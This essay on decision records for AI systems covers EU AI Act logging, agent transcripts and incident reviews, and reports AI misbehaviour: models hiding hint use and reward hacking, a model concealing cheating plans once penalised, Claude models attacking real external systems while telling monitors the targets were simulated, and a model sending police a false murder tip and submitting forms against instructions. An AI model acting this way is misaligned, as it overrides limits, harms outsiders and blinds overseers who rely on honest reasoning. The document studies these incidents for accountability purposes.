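The extractor and the labelling sorter do work similar to turning unstructured data into structured data and classifying documents, which the law firm Freshfields gives as examples of narrow procedural tasks. The plain summariser is harder to classify. Its provider would argue that the summary is preparatory and that the recruiter can open the full CV. But if she decides from the five-line summary, the tool's choice of facts may determine who gets an interview. Choosing which facts are relevant to a job also comes close to evaluating the applicant.

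A sorter that only labels documents can still keep loan officers from seeing one. If it puts an applicant's job contract in a folder called "Other" and busy officers open only "Income", they miss the contract just as they would if the software had withheld it. The provider decides whether the sorter is high-risk before selling it, and may not know which folders the officers will open. If the sorter is exempt, Article 12 requires no log of where it put the contract, and Article 86 gives the applicant no right to learn that the sorter was involved.

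Providers also assess their own systems. A provider that claims the exemption must register the system in an EU database and document its reasoning, which authorities can request. The Digital Omnibus kept the registration but removed the short summary of the provider's grounds from the entry, which will make it harder for outsiders to spot a weak claim.

A recruiter might instead paste CVs into a general chatbot. According to the European Commission, if a provider presents its system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system counts as intended for those uses too. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising suggests otherwise.

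### When an intact log cannot answer the question

A company can make a log tamper-evident by giving each entry a code computed from the previous one, so that after any later change the codes no longer match. Janssen (2026) argues in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* that such a log may still not establish the fact that a legal finding requires.

The argument concerns yes-or-no questions about particular events. A record can be used to answer one only if some procedure would reliably get the right answer from the record's contents. Under Janssen's criterion, the record must make clear which legal category the events belong to and show the relation between them that the answer depends on, such as whether one text was derived from another.

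Janssen's main example is an information barrier inside a company. AI agent A may read confidential papers in a deal room, and agent B may send messages to a trading desk. Information from the papers must not reach the traders. Suppose the log contains these entries:

| Time | Agent | Action | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | A | Read file 418 | Yes |
| 10:09 | B | Sent message 77 to desk 3 | Yes |

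Agent B may have based its message on that morning's news or on agent A's summary of the confidential papers. Information crossed the barrier only in the second case, but the log entries are the same in both. No procedure can determine from those entries which case occurred, however well the company protects the log. The refused loan had the same problem, because three different histories could have led to the same letter.

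To answer the question, an investigator needs labels showing that file 418 is confidential and that desk 3 is on the trading side, and a link showing whether message 77 drew on file 418. Without the link, she would see a confidential file and a message to traders but no connection between them, and without the labels she would not know that the barrier prohibited the message from using the file.

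The criterion also applies to human oversight. A log may show that a loan officer approved a refusal at 14:31 without showing whether the officer had the authority or enough time to overrule the system.

Janssen concedes that a record needs both labels and links but can have both and still be incomplete or false. Some transfers leave no link, as when a person reads one screen and types into another, or when information passes through a model's internal state. A summary can also destroy the connection to its source. The criterion excludes fairness and explainability, which are not yes-or-no facts about particular events. Janssen doesn't claim that the AI Act requires any specific format.

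The criterion would also be trivial if companies' logs already contained the labels and links. Janssen has designed an experiment to test whether the labels and links make a difference, but had not run it by July 2026. Three panels of experts would answer the same questions. The first would use a plain log, the second a log with links, and the third a log with links and legal labels. If the first panel did as well as the third on questions about relations between events, the criterion would be false or trivial.

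The argument is partly true by definition, since Janssen assumes that a bare log lacks the information needed. Investigators also rarely have only a log. If the company had saved the text of file 418 and message 77, an investigator could compare them, and an unusual figure in both might settle the matter without any label or link. The criterion is probably most useful before anything goes wrong. A provider could list the questions a court is likely to ask and check whether its records contain the answers.

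### The unfinished logging standard

Technical standards may supply some of the detail that Article 12 leaves out. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has cited in its Official Journal, is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write one for logging. But Mahale found that the request only requires them to cover the elements of Article 12, so it doesn't supply the missing detail either.

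CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the draft logging standard, was open for comment from May to August 20. Its headings follow Article 12, with clauses on hazardous situations, substantial modifications, and monitoring by providers and deployers, and a separate clause on biometric identification. The introduction describes requirements for "how to determine exactly which events are logged". This suggests a method for choosing events more than a fixed list, so two credit-scoring companies could follow the standard and keep rather different logs.

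The draft relies on an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, for the technical specification, and the European standard connects it to the Act. Smith reported in *Two standards, one architecture* (June 2026) that the international standard had reached its final-draft stage. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* lists June 14, 2027, as the publication date of the European version. That would leave providers less than six months before the logging duty applies to hiring and credit. In September 2026, Mahale found no harmonised standard for the AI Act in the Official Journal.

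### Who should decide what to log?

It makes sense to leave the logs' contents to standards and providers, because the Act covers systems as different as exam markers, water-supply controls and credit models. For example, a face search needs a reference database, but a CV summariser may not have one. Detailed logs also store more personal data, mostly about people who will never complain.

Legislators had no agreed format to copy. Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, reviewed more than 25 existing formats and found none that covered all of the model, the business rules, the links between systems and the human governance. Regulators could leave the format open and test an organisation's records, as The Regulatory Review essay proposes, by choosing one recent case and asking the organisation to reconstruct it from them.

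The main objection is that a provider then helps decide how much evidence will exist against it. An authority's right to see the logs is of little use if the system never recorded the relevant event. Providers may also settle for what engineers already record. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that inputs, outputs, timestamps and model versions are not enough when people and AI share the work, because many failures come from confusion about who was responsible for what. According to *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026), no single log captures the complete decision when several AI agents are involved. Relying on standards has already contributed to the sixteen-month delay, because the standards were late.

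This objection is strongest for hiring and credit, where systems make similar decisions about very many people and rejected applicants' questions are fairly predictable. For these uses, the legislators could have required logs to show what the system produced for each applicant and what the employee did next, while leaving the format to engineers. They set minimum log contents for biometric identification, so a short list for hiring and credit would not have been a radical change.

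## AI agents: full transcripts and what they leave unexplained

Max Weber's officials built up files because they could not work without writing to each other, and AI agents leave transcripts for a similar reason. A language model usually retains nothing between calls, so the software that runs an agent has to keep a list of everything that has happened so far and send it to the model before each step. Anyone who saves that list has a record of the whole task, usually much fuller than the logs the AI Act will require. If saved prompts and outputs are ever enough to reconstruct a decision, they should be enough for an agent's decisions.

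### What a transcript contains

Suppose an employee in London asks her company's booking agent to get her to a meeting in Edinburgh at 10 a.m. on Tuesday. The agent books a flight. Its transcript would contain several kinds of entry:

| Entry | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The company's standing rules and the employee's request | Spend under £250; meeting at 10 a.m. |
| Model call | The text sent to the model for one step, with the model version and settings | Everything so far, plus a list of available tools |
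| Reasoning trace | What the model writes while working towards the next step | The first train arrives too late, so search flights only |
| Tool call | A request to other software, with its details | Search London to Edinburgh, Monday evening |
| Result | What that software returned | Three flights, the cheapest at £140 |
| Final output | The action or message that ends the task | A ticket and a confirmation |

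The transcript contains the agent's decision to rule out the train and its stated reason, the arrival time. A reviewer can check most of the entries against other evidence, such as the airline's own record of the search and the booking. She can use the timetable to check whether the stated reason was a good one, but not whether it was why the model ruled out the train.

### The auditability principle

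In the Singapore Consensus's companion report on agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) make auditability one of ten principles for managing the risks of agents. An agent's decisions and actions must "remain reconstructible and verifiable by authorised parties", during a task and after it. They want the agent's developer to build logs that capture inputs, tool calls, outputs, outcomes and reasoning traces, and to give users a way to inspect them. They want the organisation using the agent to protect the logs against alteration and set up alerts. When several agents work together, whoever runs the coordinating software must keep their records consistent.

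A related principle is that each agent should have its own verifiable identity, with credentials that show who authorised it. An investigator can then distinguish what the agent did from what the employee did under the same account. The logs also need protection because they may contain sensitive material from users' requests and tool settings.

Bengio and colleagues think regulators are converging on logs that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct a chain of decisions. FINRA's advice to brokerage firms about agents is consistent with this, but the AI Act, which Bengio and colleagues cite as an example, requires less, since its Article 12 doesn't mention tamper-evidence.

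They want reasoning traces to cover "the influence of retrieved information on decisions", which is much harder to log than the other items on their list. As in Janssen's example of the information barrier, a log can show that an agent opened a document but not whether the document affected what the agent did next. The model can write that the document mattered, but then the log's accuracy depends on the model being right about what influenced it.

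### What a business customer can archive

A company that builds its own agent on a commercial model can save most of the transcript, because it writes the instructions and its own software usually carries out the tool calls and receives the results. If it buys a finished agent instead, it can save only what the seller lets it export. In either case, the company cannot archive the model itself and may never receive the full reasoning trace.

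In September 2024, OpenAI withheld the raw reasoning of o1, its first reasoning model, and showed users a summary. It wanted to monitor reasoning that it had not trained to look presentable, and it also cited competition. By 2025, developer documentation from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google described reasoning summaries. According to Anthropic's documentation, a separate model summarised the reasoning of its Claude 4 models, and customers were charged for the full reasoning rather than the shorter summary. The full reasoning came back encrypted, so customers could return it to the model for the next step but could not read it.

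For the Edinburgh trip, a summary might say only that the agent compared travel options and selected a flight. It would omit the arrival time, the one detail a reviewer could test. The company could store the encrypted version for years without being able to read it. Bengio and colleagues expect an agent's developer to log reasoning traces, but that developer is often only a customer of the company that made the model. The same split appeared in credit and hiring, where one business makes the decision and another has the explanation for it.

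A company can avoid the problem by running an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, on its own machines. It can then save the full reasoning and the model itself.

### Hints that models used but did not mention

Even a complete trace may leave out what influenced the model. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions twice, once plain and once with a hint that pointed to a particular answer. One hint was a remark that a Stanford professor believed the answer was A, and another put the answer in data attached to the question. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint was probably the cause, so the researchers checked whether the reasoning trace showed that the model had used it.

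Across six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity alone doesn't explain the omissions. The researchers also trained a model on questions where choosing a planted wrong answer earned a reward. It learned to choose that answer more than 99% of the time, but in five of six versions of the experiment it mentioned this strategy in under 2% of cases.

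Both models are now old, so the percentages are not reliable estimates for current ones. The results also depend on the choice of hints. A model can follow a hint such as "the professor says A" without writing out any reasoning. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, used more complicated hints in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When models had to work through several steps to exploit a hint, their traces almost always showed that they had used it.

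Traces therefore seem most faithful when a model has to write to reach its answer. Unfortunately, many contested decisions don't require that. An agent choosing between two similar applicants can be influenced by a name or an address without calculating anything, and its trace could discuss only the applicants' experience.

### A stated belief that failed a test

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The exercises were supposed to be cut off from the internet, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The models had repeatedly written in their reasoning traces that the real internet was part of the simulation, so Anthropic's first explanation was that they seemed to believe it.

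In September, Anthropic took that back. It wrote that it should have avoided "strong claims about what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said it believed". Its researchers had since restarted the models from chosen points in the transcripts, sometimes after editing the evidence in front of them, to see whether they acted differently. This is a counterfactual test of a stated reason, and the three models it examined in depth gave different results:

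| Model | What the original transcript suggested | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It attacked a real company because it assumed the company was part of the exercise | Added clues that nobody had authorised the attack | It attacked much less often |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It acted because it thought everything was simulated | Made it clearer that the systems were real | It behaved much the same until the evidence was unambiguous |
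| An internal research model | It stopped once it realised the systems were real | Restarted it from various points | It usually carried on attacking |

Opus 4.7's stated assumption passes the test reasonably well, since weakening it changed what the model did. Mythos 5's does not, although its belief must have had some effect, because the model did stop when the situation was unmistakable. The internal model's result shows that transcripts in general can mislead. Someone who read only the original run would conclude that this model backs off when it discovers that it could do real harm, but the reruns suggest that it may have done so only by chance.

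Anthropic found other reasons to doubt Mythos 5's account. When researchers showed separate copies of the model the same tool results without the preceding history, the copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. When researchers questioned the model afterwards, its answers were inconsistent, and it admitted possible harm more readily if they told it that no outside observer would see the answer. A model's answers about its reasons therefore have the same weakness as its trace.

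In Anthropic's replica of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models acted harmfully only after writing that their surroundings were simulated. This time they were right, so the traces can't show how they would behave on the real internet.

A customer could copy part of this method by rerunning the Edinburgh booking with the meeting moved to 3 p.m. If the agent still searched only for flights in nine runs out of ten, the train's arrival time was probably not the reason. But the customer needs the same model, and providers retire old ones. The customer also can't examine the model's internal activity. Anthropic did so for Mythos 5 and got only weak evidence.

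### Good for catching misconduct, poor for explaining choices

Reasoning traces can still help a supervisor. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to look for another's cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the reasoning and 60% when it saw only the actions. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025) covered many more models and tasks and also found that monitors did better when they could read the reasoning.

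A monitor can work well even when traces are often incomplete. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 tasks and cheats on 20. From the traces, the monitor correctly flags 15 of the 20 and wrongly flags 10 honest runs. A supervisor who checks the 25 flagged runs finds three-quarters of the cheating by reviewing a fortieth of the runs. She doesn't have to trust the traces, because she can use each one to find the relevant file and see whether the agent faked a test result.

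With an explanation, she has nothing comparable to check. If an agent rejects a job applicant and the trace mentions a gap in his employment, no file contains the real reason. She could rerun the case without the gap, but then the rerun would be her evidence, and the trace would only have suggested what to test. A trace with nothing suspicious in it is also weaker evidence than it looks. In the example, 5 of the 975 unflagged runs involved cheating, so a clean trace reduces the chance of cheating from 2% to about 0.5%.

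Admissions therefore deserve more weight than excuses. If a model writes that it will fake a result and then does so, anyone can confirm that the admission was true. When Mythos 5 wrote that its targets were simulated, it was giving a reason to carry on. Anthropic tried new monitors that read reasoning traces after the event. They caught the other incidents but would have missed this one, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that no real system was at risk.

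Anthropic's monitors that intervene during a task reliably caught these behaviours. AI control protocols, safeguards designed to work even if a model is untrustworthy, review proposed actions as well as messages. Similarly, the classifier in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* can block a tool call before it runs and alert a person.

Developers can also destroy the value of traces through training. When Baker and colleagues penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat, it learned to stop mentioning them and kept cheating. Brokerage firms keep their search terms secret for a similar reason. Anthropic (2025) stated in its documentation for Claude Opus 4.5 that it had continued to avoid training on the model's reasoning. Customers who rely on traces have no easy way to verify such choices.

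### Ninety messages for a geography question

Somebody also has to read the transcripts. Passi and Singh describe what this involves in *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society. They use the title phrase for the mistaken belief that an agent is under control once a person has been put in charge of it, while Santoro used it for the mistake of looking only at visible outcomes.

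One example is Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. Researchers asked it which two American cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. To answer, the agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, a reviewer would need half an hour to read the exchange, and longer to judge it. She might still not learn why the system chose one tool over another or treated one agent's answer as authoritative.

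The other evidence comes from a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated each fly's average speed and then averaged those across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

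The shortcut would fail on other data. If three flies move at 8, 12 and 16 millimetres a second, the middle one matches the group's average of 12. If they move at 2, 12 and 13, the average is 9, so the middle fly's speed gives the wrong answer. The researchers discovered the problem only when they reviewed how the agent had worked. Keeping transcripts succeeded here, and it didn't require a faithful account of the agent's motives. The team needed to know what the agent had calculated, and they could judge that by the standards of their field regardless of why the agent did it.

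They could do so because they knew the field. The same laboratory worries about agents moving data between two programming languages, one of which numbers items from zero and the other from one. If an agent overlooks the difference, every label shifts by one video frame, but the program runs without errors and the graph looks plausible. A transcript would contain the faulty line, but a reviewer who didn't know what to look for would miss it.

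Passi and Singh call models' accounts of their own reasoning "unstable evidence", but they are partly describing explanations that a model writes after finishing a task. Those explanations probably deserve less trust than a reasoning trace, because the model didn't use them to do the work. Passi and Singh's main recommendation, which doesn't depend on this difference, is that builders show users a few cues that matter for the task while the user can still intervene, instead of a scrolling list of everything.

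This is compatible with the Singapore principle if a company stores the full record and displays a small part of it. But a person or some software then has to choose which part to display, and that choice is an intermediate judgment, like the keyword search of a broker's emails.

Anthropic's search for incidents shows how large the task can become. The company first used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts. That scan missed a set of transcripts involving internet access, and the company found a fourth incident, from January 2026, only after it came across that set in August. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access and selected 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. At ten minutes per transcript, reading those would have taken about 770 people working full time for a year. The practical way to review records on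 this scale is to use another AI, which someone also has to supervise.

### The false murder tip

On July 18, 2026, a Claude model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, disclosed the incident along with several others.

The model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages in an automated test. One page described a real killing and included a form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, and submitted the form. The page did not describe a suspect, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The test's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal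 data, making purchases and submitting "anything destructive", but did not prohibit submitting forms.

At least three records of the tip existed. Anthropic had the transcript of the test, and the police had both the submission in the website's tip records and a notification email that their system had marked as spam. The police's copy of the message was complete, but it was written in the first person, the name and contact fields were blank, and nothing identified the sender as software. It therefore didn't show that the "witness" did not exist, which anyone who opened Anthropic's transcript could have seen at once.

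Nobody did for 72 days. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) sets out the sequence:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July | Anthropic begins reviewing old test transcripts, starting with cybersecurity |
| July 18 | Claude submits the tip |
| September 28 | Anthropic finds it in the test logs and ends the automated test |
| October 7 | Anthropic tells the police |
| October 8 | The police meet Anthropic, then find the tip and the unread email |
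| October 9 | Anthropic and the police make the incident public |

Most of the delay came from the order of the review. Anthropic began with the tests it considered most dangerous and left "lower-risk" ones, such as visiting random websites, until last. That was a sensible way to search for break-ins, but because the order followed the company's earlier guess about which tests were risky, it was slow to discover that the guess was wrong. Anthropic's huge scan for hacking incidents, described on September 9, could easily have missed a politely worded form, if it covered this test at all.

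The last nine days of the delay are harder to defend. Anthropic said it notified the police as soon as its technical review was complete. But it knew enough on September 28 to shut the test down, and the police needed only a short warning to search their own records. The tip did little damage because the spam filter caught it and the department vets tips before investigators act on them, but Anthropic could not have known on September 28 that no detective was following up on it. The police called the overall delay "unacceptable".

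Why the model submitted the tip remains uncertain. Anthropic wrote that Claude "appears to have only been producing example content for the task", a more cautious claim than its July statements about what its models believed. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic attributed most of the behaviour in its report to "persistence", which it defines as working around a restriction when a task can't be completed as given. The tip fits that definition poorly, because no instruction prohibited submitting the form and the model had nothing to work around.

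In a related test in the report, Anthropic told Claude to fill in forms and stop before the final step, but Claude submitted several of them. Anthropic, as quoted by Novaknown, explained that Claude was "expecting there to be an additional confirmation page". A log of clicks would show only that Claude disobeyed. If Anthropic's explanation is right, Claude made an honest mistake, and the company could test this by rerunning the task on a form that clearly warns there is no further page.

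Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can reliably catch such behaviour. It also said it was changing its training. Websites could also help. Bengio and colleagues describe how OpenAI's ChatGPT agent cryptographically signs its web requests so that a site can verify they came from the agent. If Claude had similarly signed the tip and the police form had checked for signatures, the department could have recognised it as automated on the night it arrived.

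Independent investigators have better access to the earlier cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic agreed to let METR examine transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and interview employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations using agents secure similar rights in advance, including access to incident records, independent review and clear procedures for reporting failures. A business customer can ask for these terms in its contract, but the Philadelphia police had no contract with Anthropic and did not know that their website was part of a test.

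## What a record of an AI-shaped decision must contain

A decision record is a file on one decision that lets an outsider reconstruct how people and software reached it. Anthropic had one for the false murder tip, but few organisations keep records this complete of the decisions they make with AI. Each of the earlier cases lacked something different, and these gaps suggest what a record should contain.

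### Ten fields

The record should begin with the question someone asked the AI, because its wording can affect the answer. The words "at all" in Fox's prompt about DEI, for example, may explain many of ChatGPT's "Yes" answers. For a scoring system, the record should begin with what the designers chose for it to predict, since predicting one missed payment is different from predicting bankruptcy.

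The record must contain the inputs as the AI received them, because they can differ from the documents in the file. Axon discards the notes that officers type into Draft One, so nobody can tell which phrases in a saved draft came from those notes.

A reviewer also needs to know the exact model version, instructions, settings and thresholds in use when the decision was made. The version number alone is not enough, because new instructions can change a content moderation model's decisions without any change to the model.

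The record should contain the output, the score, the threshold and the alternatives. Lena's credit score of 580 means little to someone who doesn't know that the bank required 600. For the retired teacher, the important alternative was the cheaper fund in ninth place.

The record needs a separate field for what the decision-maker saw and when, because a saved output may contain more than that person knew. For example, it may include a fund that a broker never saw. The output may also reach the decision-maker without being labeled as AI-generated, as ChatGPT's rationales reached McDonald.

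The record also needs the human's own view, entered before the AI's recommendation appears. Without it, reviewers could not tell from Priya's 95% agreement rate how often the AI changed her mind.

California's police law requires departments to keep the AI's first draft with the signed report, so the record shows the final action and any changes. The record should also name who had authority. The letters terminating the grants carried McDonald's name, even though Fox and Cavanaugh had overruled him.

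The later outcome becomes known after the case is closed. A platform that links each successful appeal to the original decision can find the classifier or threshold that caused the error. Solozobov's format for decision records puts the outcome in a new entry that refers to the old one, so nobody has to reopen a sealed record.

Finally, the organisation needs a random sample of cases in which it did not act, such as posts that a classifier left up or applications that software removed before Priya saw them. Someone has to examine the sampled cases.

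### A safety complaint ranked low priority

The Regulatory Review's essay imagined a firm that could not explain why its AI tool had given a complaint low priority. Suppose the firm is a large retailer and did keep a record:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question put to the AI | "Rate from 0 to 100 how soon this customer needs a reply. Summarise the complaint in one line." |
| Inputs as the AI saw them | Email: "My refund is three weeks late. The plug on the replacement heater gets very hot and has marked the wall." The tool did not receive the attached photo. |
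| System in force | Model build 4.2, instructions version 17, threshold 60. The head of customer service raised the threshold from 50 on March 2 "to shorten the urgent queue". |
| Output, score, threshold and alternatives | March 9, 09:14. Score 55, below 60, so low priority. Summary: "Customer is waiting for a refund." Alternatives: urgent queue, safety team. |
| What the human saw and when | March 12, 15:02. Dana Reid saw the summary and the label "low". She did not open the email or the photo. |
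| The human's prior view | None. The case was outside the 5% sample in which staff read the email first. |
| Final action and changes | March 12, 15:03. Reid sent the refund and closed the case. She left the label unchanged. |
| Who had authority | Reid could send any complaint to the safety team. The head of customer service could change the threshold. |
| Later outcome | Linked entry, March 20. The customer reported that the plug had melted. Nobody was hurt. |
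| Sample of cases not acted on | Staff read 200 random low-priority complaints from March. Three described a hazard. |

The retailer's message archive would hold the customer's email and a polite note about the refund. A reviewer with the full record can compare two numbers, without running any software, and see that a score of 55 would have put the complaint in the urgent queue a week earlier. She can also see that the question to the AI did not mention danger and that the summary left out the hot plug. Retraining Reid would help only a little, because her colleagues work from the same one-line summaries.

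The sample shows whether this was an isolated mistake. Three hazards in 200 complaints is 1.5%, so if the retailer ranked 9,000 complaints low in March, about 135 of them probably described a hazard. The sample is small, so the true number could be from roughly 30 to 390, but even 30 would justify changing the question.

The record doesn't show why the model chose 55 instead of 80, or whether Reid would have noticed the second sentence if she had opened the email.

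### Formats that researchers have proposed

Existing proposals differ mainly in what one record covers. In *Decision Provenance*, Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2019) propose recording the provenance of data, meaning where it came from, what happened to it and where it went, across every company involved in a decision. In the Austrian phone case, such a record could have shown whether the credit agency sent the phone company a different profile from the one it sent CK.

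Singh and colleagues describe two ways to record this history. Programmers can write code that reports the events they consider important, or the underlying platform can record every data flow it detects. The second method misses less but produces very large records. Neither method records what an employee was thinking, so someone has to enter that by hand.

In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) describe an audit trail that records the history of the system itself. It combines technical events, such as training runs and settings changes, with human approvals and waivers (permissions to skip a normal control). In one of their examples, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage, and the bank has to find out which model and instructions were in use that day and who approved them. They also built a small open-source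 version. For each request to the model, it saves mainly technical details and hashes (short codes computed from the text), so the customer's words would have to come from another log.

Solozobov's Decision Event Schema produces one record per decision. Each record has six groups of fields, but only ten fields are compulsory, and these don't include the inputs or the model's identity. He reserves the fullest records for high-stakes or unusual decisions. This saves computing time, but it could fail in the heater case. If the tool that underrated the complaint also set its risk level, the complaint would get the thinnest record. The retailer could avoid this by setting the level of detail for each type of decision in advance and keeping full records for a random sample of the decisions assigned less detail.

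The schema also requires less information when a person agrees with the AI. An employee who overrides an AI must give a reason, and the record must identify her. If the retailer classed the ranking as the model's decision, the only record of Reid's agreement would be "false" in the override field.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes an "evidence record" for AI agents that includes the whole chain of delegated authority. If a manager who can approve refunds of up to $500 uses a planning agent with a $200 limit, and that agent calls another with a $50 limit, the record preserves all three limits. The record also contains the rules applied, the resulting decision, whether each part of the computer system carried it out, links to related records, and a signature to guard against tampering. The links let an auditor distinguish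 a missing record from a period in which nothing happened, whereas deleted messages in an ordinary archive can look like inactivity.

The Regulatory Review's proof drill tests whether staff from several departments can assemble a file on one recent case in a limited time, perhaps 72 hours. The file must include timestamped records of what happened, the system in use, the inputs that mattered and their sources, the name of the person responsible, and any later checks and changes.

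| Proposal | What it would supply in the heater case | What could still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Decision provenance | Evidence that the photo never reached the tool | Why Reid left the email unopened |
| Audit trail | Who raised the threshold, when and why | The text of the complaint |
| Decision Event Schema, full version | The email, score and model version | What Reid saw on her screen |
| Evidence record | The authority behind a refund, if an agent paid it | Whether the ranking was sensible |
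| Proof drill | A file that joins these pieces | Reid's view before she saw the label |

None of the five includes a human's prior view or a sample of untouched cases. To get either, an organisation has to change how its staff work, and adopting a logging format won't do that.

### Six questions for a decision record

In *Brain API*, Chernov (2026) compared a decision record, which he calls a "decision artifact", with the ordinary log of an admission controller, software that accepts or rejects proposed changes to a company's servers. The artifact is meant to hold the request, the versions of the rules, the circumstances, the options considered, the chosen plan, the rejected options with reasons, and the grounds for the final choice.

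| Question | Decision artifact | Ordinary log |
|---|---|---|
| Did the system allow the request? | Yes | Yes |
| Which option did it use? | Yes | No |
| What else did it consider? | Yes | No |
| Why did it reject each alternative? | Yes | Yes |
| Was an acceptable alternative available? | Yes | No |
| Can someone re-derive the decision from the record? | Yes | No |

All six questions could be answered from the artifact, but only two from the log. However, Chernov chose the questions, and three of the four that couldn't be answered from the log concern a choice among options. An admission controller receives only one proposal at a time, so its log could never have contained those answers. All six questions could also be answered from Chernov's prototype, even though it recorded only three of the artifact's seven contents completely and left out the circumstances, so the questions required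 less than his own definition does.

He thinks only the last question is unaffected by his choices. He re-derived all ten decisions from the records alone. This check confirms that the system picked the highest-ranked option among those it had marked as acceptable, but it would succeed even if a mark was wrong. The test does support keeping rejected options in the record, because a reviewer cannot recover them from a log of acceptances and refusals.

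### A recorder for automated driving

Some cars already carry a recorder that shows whether a person or a machine was in control. *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), from the UN's Economic Commission for Europe, covers systems that steer a car and control its speed on motorways. While active, such a system is in "primary control" of the vehicle. The regulation, since amended, requires a time-stamped entry when the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, or begins an emergency manoeuvre. An investigator must also be able to identify the software version.

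Suppose that at 08:31:40 the system prompts the driver to take over, and she does so at 08:31:47. The system was still driving if the car crashed at 08:31:43, but she was driving if it crashed at 08:31:50.

Regulators had to define these entries carefully. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2023), a page that tracks the regulation, describes an amendment clarifying that one entry marks an aborted lane change, not the wider procedure around it. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, the responsible expert group agreed that the recorder's main purposes were to monitor safety and identify when the system was in control. Courts may use the data to decide liability, but the group did not design the recorder for that.

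In June 2026 the UN adopted broader rules for automated vehicles, which require them to record safety-relevant data and make it available for oversight (UN News, 2026). The draft global version protected the data against unauthorised access and manipulation, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A proposed amendment listed by GlobalAutoRegs would require recorders to keep images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after. Such images would help show what was in front of the car as well as who was driving.

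Offices can't copy the recorder directly, because control of a decision rarely passes from software to a person at an identifiable second. The loan officer who received a filtered file was formally in charge throughout, and recording that would hide the software's influence. But an office could log handovers as the recorder does, by noting when the AI handed over a case and when a person first opened it.

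### What the records would cost

If the retailer makes 10,000 decisions a day and keeps 50 kilobytes on each, it stores 500 megabytes a day, or about 180 gigabytes a year, which fits on an ordinary laptop. At two cents per gigabyte per month, a typical price for cloud storage in recent years, keeping a year's records would cost under $50 a year. Fifty kilobytes is a generous allowance, since Solozobov estimates 5 to 20 for his fullest records. He calculates that even the slowest method of making records tamper-evident could handle about three records a second, and the retailer produces only one every nine seconds.

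Adding one three-megabyte photo per complaint would raise the total to about 11 terabytes a year. CLEPA, the car-parts suppliers' association, raised a similar objection to the driving rules in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), warning that excessive retention could needlessly increase cloud costs. A platform that scored a billion posts a day would need 50 terabytes a day for full records, so it would have to keep very short records for most posts and full ones for a sample.

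Staff time costs the retailer far more than storage. If recording a first view takes employees two extra minutes per case in 5% of cases, the total is almost 17 hours a day. Capturing and searching records also costs money, which helps explain why some brokerage firms reported spending millions on their archives.

### False entries, privacy and lawsuits

An employee who expects an investigator to read her entry may write "reviewed in full" after only glancing at a summary. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that people have complicated incentives when a record could bring serious consequences or clear them of blame. Protection against tampering preserves false entries as well as true ones, so it doesn't help with this problem.

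It is best to have software record whatever it can observe and to store people's explanations separately. A reviewer can then check an employee's note that an email was "reviewed in full" against a log showing that nobody opened it. A model's explanations should be stored with people's as unverified statements, since reasoning traces often omit what influenced the answer. Automatic entries can also mislead, because an email may stay open while the employee is at lunch. The organisation also controls its own logging software, so an outside body should regularly receive and keep copies of the codes that reveal later changes to the records.

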